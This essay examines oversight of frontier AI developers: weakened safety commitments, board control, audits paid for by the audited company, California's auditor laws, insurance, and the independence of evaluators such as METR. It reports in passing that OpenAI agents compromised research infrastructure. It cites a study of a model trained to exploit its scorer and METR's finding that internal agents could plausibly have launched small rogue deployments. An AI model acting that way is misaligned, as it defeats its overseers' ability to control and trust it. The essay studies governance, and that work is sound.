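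Outsiders have these numbers only because two companies chose to release them. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says that evidence on automated AI research depends almost entirely on patchy, voluntary disclosures. Companies can also stop disclosing. Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, scored developers out of 100 for openness and found that the average had fallen from 58 to 40 in a year. Part of the fall occurred because they had changed many of the questions and added new companies, including xAI, which scored 14. But some companies did withdraw information. In 2024, for example, AI21 Labs published the computing power and energy it used for training, but in 2025 it did not.

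### Promises the company can rewrite

In its 2023 policy, Anthropic promised to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3, so that the next set of rules would be settled before anyone had a nearly finished product to sell. When Claude Opus 4 came out under ASL-3 in May 2025, the policy in force did not fully define ASL-4. For *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, Obsolete asked the company why. A spokesperson called the 2023 policy outdated and said that an October 2024 revision had changed how the levels worked. Anthropic later added that the current policy did give capability thresholds for ASL-4. Obsolete replied that Anthropic had originally also promised "warning sign evaluations", the tests that would show a model approaching the threshold, and that these were still missing.

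Anthropic disclosed the change in a marked-up copy of the policy linked from its website, but not in the main list of changes. The spokesperson also disputed that the company could alter the policy whenever it liked, because the chief executive and the responsible scaling officer have to propose changes and the board has to approve them, in consultation with the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust. But apart from the trustees, whom the board only has to consult, everyone in that process is an executive or director of Anthropic.

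Anthropic made a bigger change in February 2026. Since 2023 it had promised to pause if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. The new version of its policy dropped that promise for cases where the company has no significant lead over its competitors. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, told Time magazine that nobody would benefit if the company stopped training models while its competitors raced ahead.

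That argument may well be right, since the public is worse off if a careful company stops and a careless one takes its place. But Anthropic also had competitors in 2023, when the promise didn't restrict it because its models were nowhere near the threshold. Under the new policy, Anthropic also judges how far ahead it is. OpenAI's 2025 framework already included a similar exception, which allows OpenAI to relax its requirements if a competitor releases a dangerous system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised to announce any such change publicly.

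### The dismissal of Sam Altman

Boards are supposed to prevent executives from making all these decisions alone. On 17 November 2023, the board of the nonprofit that controlled OpenAI dismissed Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. The board had the legal power to do this, and no shareholder could overrule it. But more than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor. Altman returned within five days, and three of the four directors who had voted against him left the board.

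The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to review the events behind Altman's dismissal. The two directors in charge of the review, Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, had joined the board under the deal that brought Altman back. The lawyers interviewed dozens of people and went through more than 30,000 documents. In March 2024 OpenAI published a summary of a few paragraphs. According to the summary, the lawyers found that a breakdown in trust, not concerns about product safety, had led to the dismissal. They also found that the old board had acted within its discretion but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". OpenAI put him back on the board the day it published the summary.

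OpenAI did not publish a full report or any of the evidence. Two months later, Helen Toner, one of the directors who had left, said in a podcast that Altman had several times given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. Taylor answered by citing the WilmerHale review. A reader of the summary cannot tell whether the lawyers examined Toner's allegation and rejected it or treated it as outside the scope of their review.

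### OpenAI's committee and Anthropic's trust

OpenAI set up a Safety and Security Committee in May 2024. Altman was a member at first, so he helped oversee his own decisions, but he left that September. Since the company restructured in October 2025, the committee has belonged to the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that appoints the company's directors and can remove them at any time. The committee can halt a model's release even if the model has passed the company's own thresholds, which gives it more formal power than any other internal body at either company.

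The members of OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee are directors of the OpenAI Foundation, and those directors choose their own successors. The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, does not sit on the company's board. At the time of the restructuring, nearly all the other Foundation directors, including Altman, sat on both boards, so the nonprofit's board was mostly made up of the people it was supposed to supervise. OpenAI agreed to these arrangements with the attorneys general of Delaware and California, who can enforce them in court. No other outsiders have a clear legal power to protect the committee's independence.

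Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is a small group of trustees with no financial stake in the company. Anthropic picked the first trustees, but the trustees now elect their successors, and each serves a one-year term. They hold a special class of shares that lets them appoint and remove some of the company's directors, and eventually a majority of them. They were slow to use this power. Obsolete notes that, according to Time, the Trust was due to appoint three of five directors by November 2024, but that Anthropic's website listed only four directors in May 2025. In April 2026, Anthropic announced that the Trust's appointees had become a majority of the board.

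The Trust cannot block a model's release. Its trustees could replace directors, who could then overrule or dismiss the chief executive, but the model may be on sale long before they finish. A large enough majority of shareholders can also change the Trust's powers without the trustees' consent. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that the company is preparing to list on the stock market, which will change who those shareholders are.

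### The case for self-review

Developers have good reasons for keeping much of this work in-house. Few outsiders know how to test a frontier model for dangerous abilities, and the people who trained it know its quirks. Developers can also act faster than a regulator could. On 20 July 2026, after discovering that its agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI shut down its training system and brought it back with tighter restrictions. For two weeks it also paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, on the latest models it meant to release.

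Speed can also hurt a review. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time for safety tests from months to days. And when a company restricts its own work, it can move that work elsewhere. In August OpenAI put tighter security rules on Astra, its most capable model, because of its possible cyber abilities. According to figures OpenAI itself published, the computing power for reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59 per cent the following week, but other models took up about 85 per cent of what this freed. The shift may have been harmless, since the rules concerned the dangers of one model. It would matter much more if a pause were meant to slow research as a whole.

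The argument from secrecy has become more important as companies publish more about their research. METR made an outside estimate of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's work, and its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that the company redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He said the details were commercially sensitive and could also show other developers how to go faster, which would increase the risks that worried METR.

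Both reasons are plausible, but only the second is about safety, and readers cannot tell which one applied to a blacked-out paragraph. The need for secrecy can justify keeping evidence from the public, but not from a reviewer who has agreed to protect it, as METR's access to the private material shows.

### Auditors who report to the board

Banks and listed companies have long had a way of checking themselves that keeps secrets inside. Internal auditors work for the company but report to its board instead of to the managers whose work they examine. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, consider how an AI developer could adopt it. A chief audit executive would draw up a plan based on the company's biggest risks, and the board would approve it. The auditors could then examine three things:

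- the model itself, including whether the tests for dangerous abilities reflect how it really behaves
- the systems around it, such as the protection of the model's files against theft
- the company's decisions, including who can override a safety rule and whether warnings reach the board

Checks on the model give the most direct evidence of danger but go out of date fastest. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major releases come about every 110 days, so an annual audit would miss two or three models before the next one. Checks on the company's decisions stay useful for longer and need expertise that is easier to find. They would also fill a gap, since Gomez and colleagues found little evidence that outside reviews currently cover governance or compliance with the safety frameworks.

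A company could employ all its auditors, hire an outside firm or combine the two. Employees are less likely to leak information, but outsiders are more independent. Gomez and colleagues favour an internal chief who brings in outside specialists and gives each only the access they need. Many developers have already signed a European code of practice that requires them to make somebody responsible for assessing how they manage severe risks, and to have the results reported to the board, but lets each company decide who that is.

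An internal auditor could report a serious problem straight to the board. At present, an employee who finds one may have to report it to the executive who wants to release the model. The lawyer Jonas Schuett, who made an early case for internal audit at AI companies in 2024, warned that auditors would find it hard to stay independent in fast-moving companies run by their founders.

The design also depends on the board at nearly every stage. The board approves the questions, receives the answers and decides whether to act, and it does not have to publish the answers. The auditors report to the board even when they are examining how well it has overseen safety. A board that is loyal to the chief executive can ignore their findings. Even if a board does act, staff and investors may force it to reverse its decision, as happened at OpenAI in 2023.

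Auditors would also mostly check whether the company follows its own rules. In January 2026, an auditor at Anthropic could have warned the board that the company was not ready to keep its promise to pause, but by March there was no such promise to check.

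## When the reviewed party hires the auditor

An outside auditor may depend for its income on the company it examines, even though it does not answer to that company's chief executive. Listed companies choose and pay the accounting firms that check their books. AI developers often have more freedom, because they can decide whether to have an outside assessment at all. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an association of developers, describes such assessments as something to use "where appropriate", alongside the work of the companies' own teams. New laws and bills would make outside audits more common but would generally leave the developer to choose and pay the auditor.

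### What an honest report can cost

Suppose an auditor finds a serious fault at a client that pays it 10 a year (the currency doesn't matter) and would otherwise stay for another five years. If the auditor reports the fault, the client will hire somebody else, and the auditor will lose 50. If it leaves the fault out, there is a 10 per cent chance that somebody finds out and that the auditor suffers a penalty of 200 in fines and lost business. Shading the report pays when

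$$F \times T > q \times D$$

where $F$ is the yearly fee, $T$ the number of years at stake, $q$ the chance of exposure and $D$ the penalty. Here the auditor compares a certain loss of 50 with an expected loss of 20, so it gains by shading. If the chance of exposure were 30 per cent, the expected penalty would be 60 and honesty would pay. The two sides balance at 25 per cent.

The numbers are invented, and the model leaves out conscience, which keeps many auditors honest when they could profit by lying, but it is still useful for comparing reforms. If an outside body assigns auditors at random, the next job no longer depends on pleasing this client, so an honest auditor loses no fees and even a small chance of exposure makes honesty the better choice. A contract that the client cannot cancel also helps, though the problem comes back at renewal. A government that can withdraw the auditor's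 licence raises $D$, because the auditor would lose all its clients. But a penalty of 2,000 with a 1 per cent chance of exposure gives the same expected penalty as before, 20, so licensing achieves little if nobody rechecks the auditor's work.

DeAngelo expected large audit firms to resist pressure from a client because they have so many other clients to lose. Arthur Andersen was one of the five largest audit firms in the world when its client Enron, a Texas energy company, collapsed in 2001. Enron had paid Andersen about $52 million the year before, more than half of it for work other than the audit. Andersen as a whole had far more than that at stake, and in 2002 it stopped auditing public companies. But the Houston partners who handled Enron depended heavily on that one account, so the model should count how much a fee matters to the people who write the report rather than to the whole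 firm.

### Pollution audits in Gujarat

The best experiment on this problem comes from the Indian state of Gujarat. Plants there that might pollute heavily have to submit a yearly report from a private environmental auditor, and each plant chose its own auditor and paid for the report. For *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013) had independent teams measure the same plants again. Auditors had reported that 7 per cent of plants broke the limit on particulates (soot and dust) from their chimneys, but the independent teams found that 59 per cent did. The auditors' readings also bunched just below the legal limit, which accurate readings would not do.

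The experiment ran for two years and covered 473 plants in and around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. At about half of them, which the researchers chose at random, they and the state's pollution board changed the auditors' terms:

1. They assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
2. They paid the auditor a flat fee from a central pool, high enough to cover the cost of doing the job properly.
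3. They sent independent technical staff to repeat a random sample of the auditors' measurements.
4. In the second year, they also paid auditors more for readings that agreed with these back-checks.

The other plants went on hiring their own auditors. Auditors under the new terms were 80 per cent less likely to falsely report a plant as within the limit. Some audit firms worked under both sets of terms, and they reported more truthfully under the new ones, so the improvement did not depend on finding more honest auditors.

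The plants also polluted less. The average drop in emissions was modest, at about 0.21 standard deviations, but the worst polluters made the largest cuts. They had the most to fear from an accurate report because the board saved its harshest penalties, such as closing a plant, for extreme violations. If the board had ignored the reports, making them more truthful would probably not have reduced pollution.

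The experiment cannot show which change caused the results, because every plant in the treatment group got all of them. In the fee model, random assignment and central payment remove the lost fees, back-checks raise the chance of exposure, and the bonus rewards accuracy directly. Any one of these might have been enough. The flat fee may also have mattered because an auditor paid less than the tests cost is likely to invent the readings, whoever hires it. The bonus started a year after the other changes, but comparing the two years would not isolate its effect, because by then the auditors had also had a year to learn how the back-checks worked.

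A government could use the same method on AI developers by keeping a list of qualified evaluators, collecting a levy from the developers and drawing an evaluator from the list for each audit. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes a voluntary version of the levy, in which the frontier companies would pay into a common fund and the Frontier Model Forum would get it started. Pooling the money weakens the link between what a company pays and the verdict it receives. But the Forum's members are developers, so evaluators would still depend on the industry as a whole.

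AI models are harder to audit than chimneys. An engineer can recheck a chimney a week later with the same instrument and against the same legal limit, whereas evaluators disagree about how to test models for some dangerous abilities. There are also few developers and few evaluators, so even if a lottery assigned the audits, each evaluator would keep meeting the same companies and might hope for a consulting contract or a job from one of them. Developers would object to showing their secrets to an evaluator they had not chosen. Letting them reject some names would meet that objection, but they could use this right to remove the most capable evaluators, much as the parties removed competent members under Grenville's Act.

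### Planted faults

Somebody also has to make sure that the people doing back-checks actually look. The economist David Rahman proposed an answer in *But Who Will Monitor the Monitor?* (2012). In his model, an employer hires a worker and a monitor to watch him. If the worker never shirks, the monitor has nothing to find and can stop looking without anyone noticing, and then the worker can start to shirk. To prevent this, the employer secretly tells the worker to shirk now and then, and rewards the monitor for catching him.

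For an auditor, this means hiding faults in the material and paying for each one it reports. If checking a file costs the auditor $c$ in effort, a fraction $m$ of files contain a planted fault and the reward for each is $b$, checking is worthwhile when

$$m \times b > c$$

If 5 per cent of files contain faults and checking each file costs 1, the reward for finding a fault has to exceed 20. The contract also has to penalise false alarms, or the auditor could report a fault in every file without opening any.

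Planted faults also help against an auditor that looks but keeps quiet. Return to the auditor who earns 10 a year and faces a 10 per cent chance of exposure. Suppose a regulator plants the fault in one audit out of five, and the auditor cannot tell which. If it suppresses a fault, there is a 20 per cent chance that the regulator put it there and will know, plus a 10 per cent chance of exposure in the other cases:

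$$0.2 + 0.8 \times 0.1 = 0.28$$

The expected penalty rises from 20 to 56, which is more than the 50 in fees, so shading no longer pays.

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, trained a model with the hidden goal of exploiting flaws in the system that scored its answers. They asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. Three succeeded. The fourth, which could send the model questions but could not see its internal workings or training data, failed. The exercise tested the teams' skill and access rather than their honesty, since all four wanted to find the fault and none had a client to please.

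A handful of planted faults is too few to measure an auditor's detection rate well. An auditor that catches only half of all faults will find three out of three about one time in eight. If an auditor finds twenty out of twenty, its true rate is probably above 86 per cent, because an auditor at that rate would get a perfect score only about one time in twenty. The planted faults also have to resemble real ones in type and difficulty. Somebody other than the developer has to choose them, or they have to be kept secret from the staff who deal with the auditor, because otherwise the developer could tell the auditor where they are.

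### The case for licensed private verifiers

Most current proposals rely on licences instead of lotteries. The state decides what outcomes it wants and licenses private bodies, which advocates call independent verification organisations, to check that developers achieve them. The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield calls this "regulatory markets" and developed it for AI with Jack Clark, later a co-founder of Anthropic. Under her plan, developers must buy oversight from a licensed private regulator. The policy analyst Dean Ball compares his version, which developers could choose to join, to bank supervision. Participants that met a heightened standard of care would be protected from lawsuits over what users did with their models. The nonprofit Fathom has turned Ball's idea into model legislation, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*.

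Supporters of private verifiers argue that legislators and civil servants understand frontier models less well than the people who build them, and that a rule taking two years to write may be out of date when it takes effect. They say private specialists can update their tests faster and that competition gives them a reason to. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* adds that the builder, the tester and the body that sets the standard would be three separate organisations.

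Public companies hire their own auditors, and US regulators let Boeing's own employees do much of the certification work on the 737 MAX, two of which crashed within five months and killed 346 people. These facts make two comparisons in a Fortune opinion piece (2026) less reassuring than they sound. The piece points out that Boeing would not decide alone whether a plane with a structural problem was ready to fly, and that public companies do not decide whether their own accounts deserve a clean audit.

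The Institute for Law & AI's essay accepts much of the diagnosis but objects that developers would typically select and pay their verifiers. Competition can then push standards down, because developers will prefer verifiers that let them pass as well as ones that are quick, cheap and competent. Hadfield's answer is for the state to license verifiers and hold them accountable for outcomes. This works well where bad outcomes are common enough to count, but catastrophes are too rare. Suppose one verifier's clients run a 1 per cent risk of disaster each year and another's run a 5 per cent risk. The first group has a 95 per cent chance of avoiding disaster for five years, and the second has a 77 per cent chance. A regulator that sees no disasters in that time learns very little about which verifier is better.

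### California's two laws

California's verification bill, SB 813, became law on 9 September 2026, as CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), a record of the bill's progress and text, shows. *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, and the trade publication CIO Dive both confirm that the governor signed it. But the Institute for Law & AI's essay says that the bill failed.

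The legal protection that the essay describes did fail. The bill originally gave developers civil immunity for harm from any model that a private body had certified, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025). Legislators later weakened this to a presumption that a certified developer had taken reasonable care, which an injured person could try to rebut, and then removed it. Under the final text, a court may treat an audit as relevant evidence but not as conclusive. Developers therefore cannot gain immunity by hiring a lenient verifier, but they also have much less reason to hire a strict one.

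By January 2028 the state's Government Operations Agency has to publish criteria for designating verifiers and procedures for suspending them or ending their designation. Grounds for either include conflicts of interest, misleading reports and poor cybersecurity. Developers do not have to hire a verifier, but those that do may pay market rates as long as the fee does not depend on the result. That rule bars direct payment for a favorable result, but the pressure in the fee model comes from the prospect of next year's contract, and the law does not restrict the developer from hiring a different verifier.

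The bill's scope also shrank in the legislature. A member of Fathom, which sponsored the bill, had promised "an independent crash test of the products themselves" in the Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*. The version that legislators considered in July would have created a commission to write standards for safe systems, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026). Two of its seven members would have represented businesses that develop or deploy AI. The enacted law has no commission. It defines a covered audit as a check on the internal controls that a company needs to comply with state law, although a verifier must also show that it can assess the risks of an AI system. Each verifier proposes its own benchmarks and methods when it applies. The agency must consult working groups that include safety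 experts and engineers from competing AI companies.

A companion law, AB 1405, was enacted on the same day and covers all auditors who do such checks, designated or not (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026). From January 2029, nobody may sell a covered AI audit in California without registering with the agency, which can investigate complaints and remove auditors from the register. An auditor must turn down work if a financial or personal tie would reasonably be expected to impair its independence, and it may not audit systems it helped to design. It may not assign anyone who, in the previous twelve months, held a responsible job at the client in the area being audited. The law protects the auditor's employees from retaliation if they report misconduct to the state. Licensed accountants can follow their profession's independence rules instead, and their own board investigates complaints against them.

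AB 1405 expressly provides that a reasonable fee from the client does not count as a conflict of interest. An earlier draft barred auditors from taking a job with a client for twelve months after the audit, but the enacted version bars individuals from seeking or accepting one only while they are working on the audit. An auditor who hopes to work for the client can therefore sign a favourable report and apply for a job as soon as the audit ends.

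### Congress, Connecticut and the White House

The federal FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in the House in July 2026, would go further than California. According to the Institute for Law & AI's essay, the largest developers would have to hire licensed verifiers to audit their risk management and report to federal overseers. A developer that disliked a strict verifier could not go without verification, but it could still look for a more lenient verifier. The government would see the reports, though, and might notice if a developer kept changing verifiers.

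Connecticut's law, passed in the spring of 2026, created a pilot lasting several years in which the state's consumer protection department may approve up to five verifiers. Certification would help a company in court but would not fully shield it. The cap of five limits how far a developer can shop around, but it also means each verifier could depend on very few clients.

The voluntary White House Accord of 29 September 2026 calls on signatories to set up internal controls and bring in outside auditors or evaluators. An independent committee of each company's board is supposed to oversee the findings. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the Accord does not define who qualifies as an auditor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. One company could hire a rigorous evaluator, another could hire the firm that designed its controls, and both would meet the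 Accord's terms. Avani Desai runs a company that sells accredited AI audits and would benefit from stricter qualifications, but her description of the gap is easy to check against the Accord's text.

A developer that chooses its own auditor can normally choose a different one next time. The table compares the schemes with the new terms in Gujarat.

| Scheme | Who selects the auditor | Who pays | Who licenses | Who can drop the auditor |
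|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat experiment | A random draw | A central pool | The pollution board | The organisers, but not the plant |
| California | The developer | The developer | The Government Operations Agency | The developer; the agency can also strike it off |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | The developer | The developer | The federal government | The developer, by retaining another licensed verifier |
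| Connecticut pilot | The developer | The developer | The consumer protection department | The developer, by using another approved verifier |
| White House Accord | The developer | The developer, in practice | Nobody | The developer |

Anthropic's own proposal of June 2026, which the California committee's July analysis quotes, would also leave the hiring to developers. Each developer would have to engage at least one qualified evaluator with no financial interest in the company, and the individuals on the review would have to be free of major conflicts of interest.

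Brundage and colleagues recommend several safeguards that none of these schemes fully adopts. They want standard contract terms that stop companies from shopping for favourable auditors, and a waiting period for people who move between developers and auditors. They also call for urgent work on payment models that make auditors less dependent on the companies they audit. Ball and a member of Fathom co-wrote the paper, so some supporters of private verifiers share this worry about payment.

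### Insurance instead of auditors

The Institute for Law & AI's essay proposes mandatory liability insurance. An insurer loses its own money if it misjudges a developer, so it has a reason to inspect carefully even though the developer pays the premium.

Suppose, using the same invented numbers, that an insurer collects a premium of 10 a year from a developer and discovers a fault that adds 3 percentage points to the yearly chance of a claim for 1,000. Ignoring the fault would cost the insurer 30 a year on average, so it would rather raise the premium or lose the customer. But insurers cap what they will pay. If the policy covers only the first 200 of any loss, ignoring the fault costs an average of 6 a year, which is less than the premium, so the insurer would rather ignore it and keep the customer.

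The usual objection to insurance is moral hazard, meaning that people who have it may take less care. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) collects cases in which insurers reduced harm and cases in which they increased it. One condition that favours insurance is that the insured company could not pay for all the damage it might do. A developer worth $100 billion has no financial reason to prevent the part of a disaster that costs more than that, so its incentives are too weak even without insurance. A second essay from the Institute for Law & AI, by someone who works for an AI insurance start-up, compares this to fire insurance. A homeowner who fireproofs a house gets nothing for also protecting the neighbours, but a company that insures the whole street saves money on every house.

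Insurers also need data on losses, and AI has produced few large ones. They had a similar problem with cyberattacks. Another essay from the Institute for Law & AI recounts that most organisations kept attacks quiet to protect their reputation, so early cyber policies mainly covered data breaches, which state laws required companies to report. Even with more data, insurers struggled because attackers kept changing their methods, and AI capabilities are changing at least as quickly. CSIS, a Washington think tank, recommends a federal database of AI incidents in *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, because insurers cannot price policies sensibly without knowing how often losses occur and how large they are.

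For now, some insurers would rather not cover AI. Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* cites a Financial Times report that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked regulators for permission to limit their liability for mistakes by chatbots and AI agents. Another insurer, Mosaic, called the technology too much of a "black box". A law could require developers to buy insurance, but if no insurer offers it at a price they can afford, either the government has to step in or the developers have to stop.

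The largest disasters are the hardest to insure. An insurer cannot pay out more than it owns, so its own incentives also fade once the possible damage gets large enough. Trout (2024) therefore proposes that the government cover such losses itself and charge each developer a fee that reflects its risk. Developers of models above a certain size would have to take part. Trout acknowledges that even a government could not compensate anyone for an existential catastrophe. The government would also need its own reviewers to judge how risky each developer is.

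The CSIS paper likewise recommends licensing independent verifiers alongside its insurance reforms. Insurance may therefore be most useful for changing who hires the verifier. An insurer that has to pay for mistakes wants an accurate report, at least up to the limit of the policy, whereas a developer mainly wants a favourable one.

### Evaluators that live on donations

Some evaluators avoid client fees. METR, for example, relies on donations and says it takes no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, though the companies have given it free access to their models. Tech Policy Press's proposal for a common fund describes philanthropy as too unpredictable and small to support the number of assessments that will be needed.

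*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) makes a more serious complaint about the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organisations that includes METR. It traces who funds the members and where their staff used to work. Billionaires invest in AI companies and also give to charities that support the evaluators. Staff move between the companies, the charities and the evaluators. The chief executive of one member, Guidelight, had earlier advised OpenAI on policy and run the AI programme of a charity in the same network. Bak-Coleman asks how people would react if a charity with ties to BP's and Shell's investors funded the inspectors of those companies.

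Bak-Coleman borrows his test from METR's own conflict-of-interest policy. The test is whether a reasonable outsider who knew the full details would trust the assessment materially less, and he thinks one would. He expects people to reply that some donors have moved their shares into charitable vehicles and that former employees have sold theirs, but he says he objects to the structure, not to anyone's intentions.

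The funding links create an opportunity for influence, but they don't show that anyone used it. The direction of any bias is also unclear. A donor with shares in Anthropic might prefer a gentle report on Anthropic and a harsh one on OpenAI. Many of the same donors give money because they think AI is very dangerous, which would push evaluators towards alarm. METR has also publicly disagreed with Anthropic's assessment of its own risks more than once, which counts against the idea that METR's donors have bought a friendly verdict. But outsiders can't easily tell how much harsher METR might have been with other funding.

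The network also extends to the insurance alternative. Bak-Coleman notes that Rajiv Dattani, a METR board member and its former chief operating officer, was a founding adviser to another evaluator, Transluce. The paper by Brundage and colleagues lists his affiliation as the AI Underwriting Company. Few people understand both frontier models and risk assessment, so a rule that excluded everyone with ties to others in the field might leave nobody competent to do the work.

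### The AEF-1 standard and its critic

After Bak-Coleman's first article, people involved in the Forum pointed him to its independence rules, *AEF-1: Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*. The document, about 19 pages long, requires among other things that the developer have no organisational or financial control over the evaluator, and that the evaluator disclose potential conflicts of interest. A checklist covers whether any evaluation staff also work for the developer or its direct competitors.

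In his reply, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) objects above all to the word "simultaneously", which leaves out people who recently left the company, used to consult for it or are about to join it. Scientific journals usually ask about the past few years; PNAS asks about the previous 48 months. He gives the example of METR's assessment of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, where the checklist entry for simultaneous employment was "No" although one of the evaluators was in talks with Anthropic about a job.

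METR disclosed the talks itself, on the page that Bak-Coleman cites. Readers can therefore discount the report, but they cannot tell by how much, so it would have been better to take the evaluator off the project. California's AB 1405 will forbid individuals from negotiating for a job with a client during a covered audit, but it probably would not cover an assessment of research speed. In another of Bak-Coleman's examples, a researcher left OpenAI for METR and later worked on a METR report that evaluated OpenAI. The report's checklist did not mention the earlier job. AB 1405's twelve-month rule might apply to a case like this, but only if the researcher had been responsible, in the old job, for what the audit covered.

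His second objection is that AEF-1 forbids the developer under evaluation from controlling the evaluator, but only requires the evaluator to disclose shareholdings held by the developer's rivals. In November 2026 OpenAI announced that Goodfire, an AI research company, would be one of its embedded assessors. Anthropic had invested in Goodfire in April 2025. Nothing in the public announcements suggests that Anthropic controls Goodfire, and a rival's influence would more likely make a report on OpenAI too harsh than too kind. That would not be capture by the reviewed party, but OpenAI could use the investment as a reason to dismiss an accurate report. US heart specialists have a stricter rule for their treatment guidelines. A panel member with ties to a competing manufacturer may join the discussion but not vote on the recommendations those ties affect.

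Bak-Coleman also criticises how AEF-1 treats family, friends and colleagues, and says it lets an evaluator's donors keep undisclosed stakes in AI companies. His objection about future access is probably the hardest for any disclosure form to address. An evaluator that takes no fee still needs the developer to invite it back. In the fee model, access replaces money on the left-hand side. Nearly every evaluator that works inside a developer has this conflict, so disclosing it would not help a reader choose between evaluators. The conflict would weaken if a regulator assigned evaluators and developers had to admit them.

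## What outside evaluators of AI may see and publish

METR doesn't charge AI companies for its evaluations, but it cannot examine an unreleased model unless the developer gives it access. METR's website lists 15 evaluation reports on particular models. METR produced 12 of them in partnership with a developer, including all those on OpenAI and Anthropic models. The other three cover DeepSeek and Qwen, Chinese model families that anyone can download.

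A developer that admits an evaluator can also decide which questions the evaluator may investigate, what it may publish and whether to invite it again. Developers also give METR free tokens (the units in which they meter the use of their models), which it spends on its own research. But according to METR's *Updates*, donors promised it about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, so it could presumably buy tokens if it had to.

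### Four companies in one report

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally. METR wanted to know whether such agents could start a "rogue deployment", in which a group of them runs without any human's knowledge or permission.

Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought, the text a model produces while it works through a problem. Each also supplied non-public information about what the models could do, how its staff used and monitored AI, and the pace of progress. METR wrote a private report for each company, asked which non-public details it could disclose, and then wrote the public report. METR concluded that in February and March the agents could plausibly have started small rogue deployments, but could not have made them very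 hard to stop.

Under some earlier agreements, METR had to submit its evaluation reports to the company for approval. This time the companies had no right to approve the public report. They received a draft a week before publication, and METR made only minor changes in response, to correct errors or add information.

Other terms favoured the companies. Any of them could withdraw without explanation until it had approved the use of its non-public information, and METR would not have announced its departure. The companies with the worst private reports have the strongest reason to leave. Suppose that a share $b$ of the companies that join have a serious problem, that each of these leaves with probability $w$, and that the others all stay. Among those that remain, the share with a serious problem is

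$$\frac{b(1-w)}{1-bw}$$

If 40 per cent of companies start with a problem and half of those leave, only 25 per cent of the companies in the public report will have one. In this case the four that stayed include most of the leading American developers, so a secret departure could not have changed the overall findings much. But the right to leave gives a company bargaining power even if it never leaves, because METR would lose weeks of work if it did.

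The companies could also remove or anonymise any non-public information about themselves. METR noted a redaction only when it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. It acknowledges that this judgment was subjective, and that readers were not told about the removal of some interesting supporting details.

METR also disclosed that its need for good working relationships with companies affected how hard it resisted redactions. It sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant" to its main assessment. A careful editor would cut many such claims anyway, but METR had a reason to apply the test more strictly to criticism than to praise, and outsiders can't see which claims it dropped. It also tried not to invite obvious comparisons between the companies, which reduced the embarrassment to the weakest companies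 and probably the pressure on them to improve.

METR still stands by its conclusions and says that, apart from the exceptions it notes, no redacted information was important to them. It also says the companies gave it more direct access and more editorial independence than in any earlier evaluation. It calls the exercise a pilot that it did not design to hold companies firmly to account, and it wants clearer disclosure standards next time. The main finding also supports METR's account, since few companies would choose to announce that their own agents might go rogue. However, the finding covers all four companies together, so no single company had to answer for it.

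A reader commented under METR's post that the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation. That is probably true, but METR has still criticised companies it hoped to work with again. In its May review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) pointed out that the company had counted a missing answer in its staff survey as a negative answer. Three months later METR began a much larger project at Anthropic.

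### Eleven weeks of Anthropic's data

On 5 November 2026 METR published its assessment of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. METR's staff had worked on the assessment from 12 August to 29 October, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, a newsletter post by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, reproduces METR's summary of what it saw. Anthropic shared test scores for unreleased models, figures on computing power and spending on AI agents, internal surveys, and documents about research that AI had done on its own. METR also held about 15 interviews with key staff, on a wide range of topics that left out the most sensitive ones. Two Anthropic researchers gave the project a great deal of their time. In a small number of cases the company kept relevant information even from METR.

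METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. Project members still disagreed, although most thought a doubling likely, according to uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, a German translation of METR's text.

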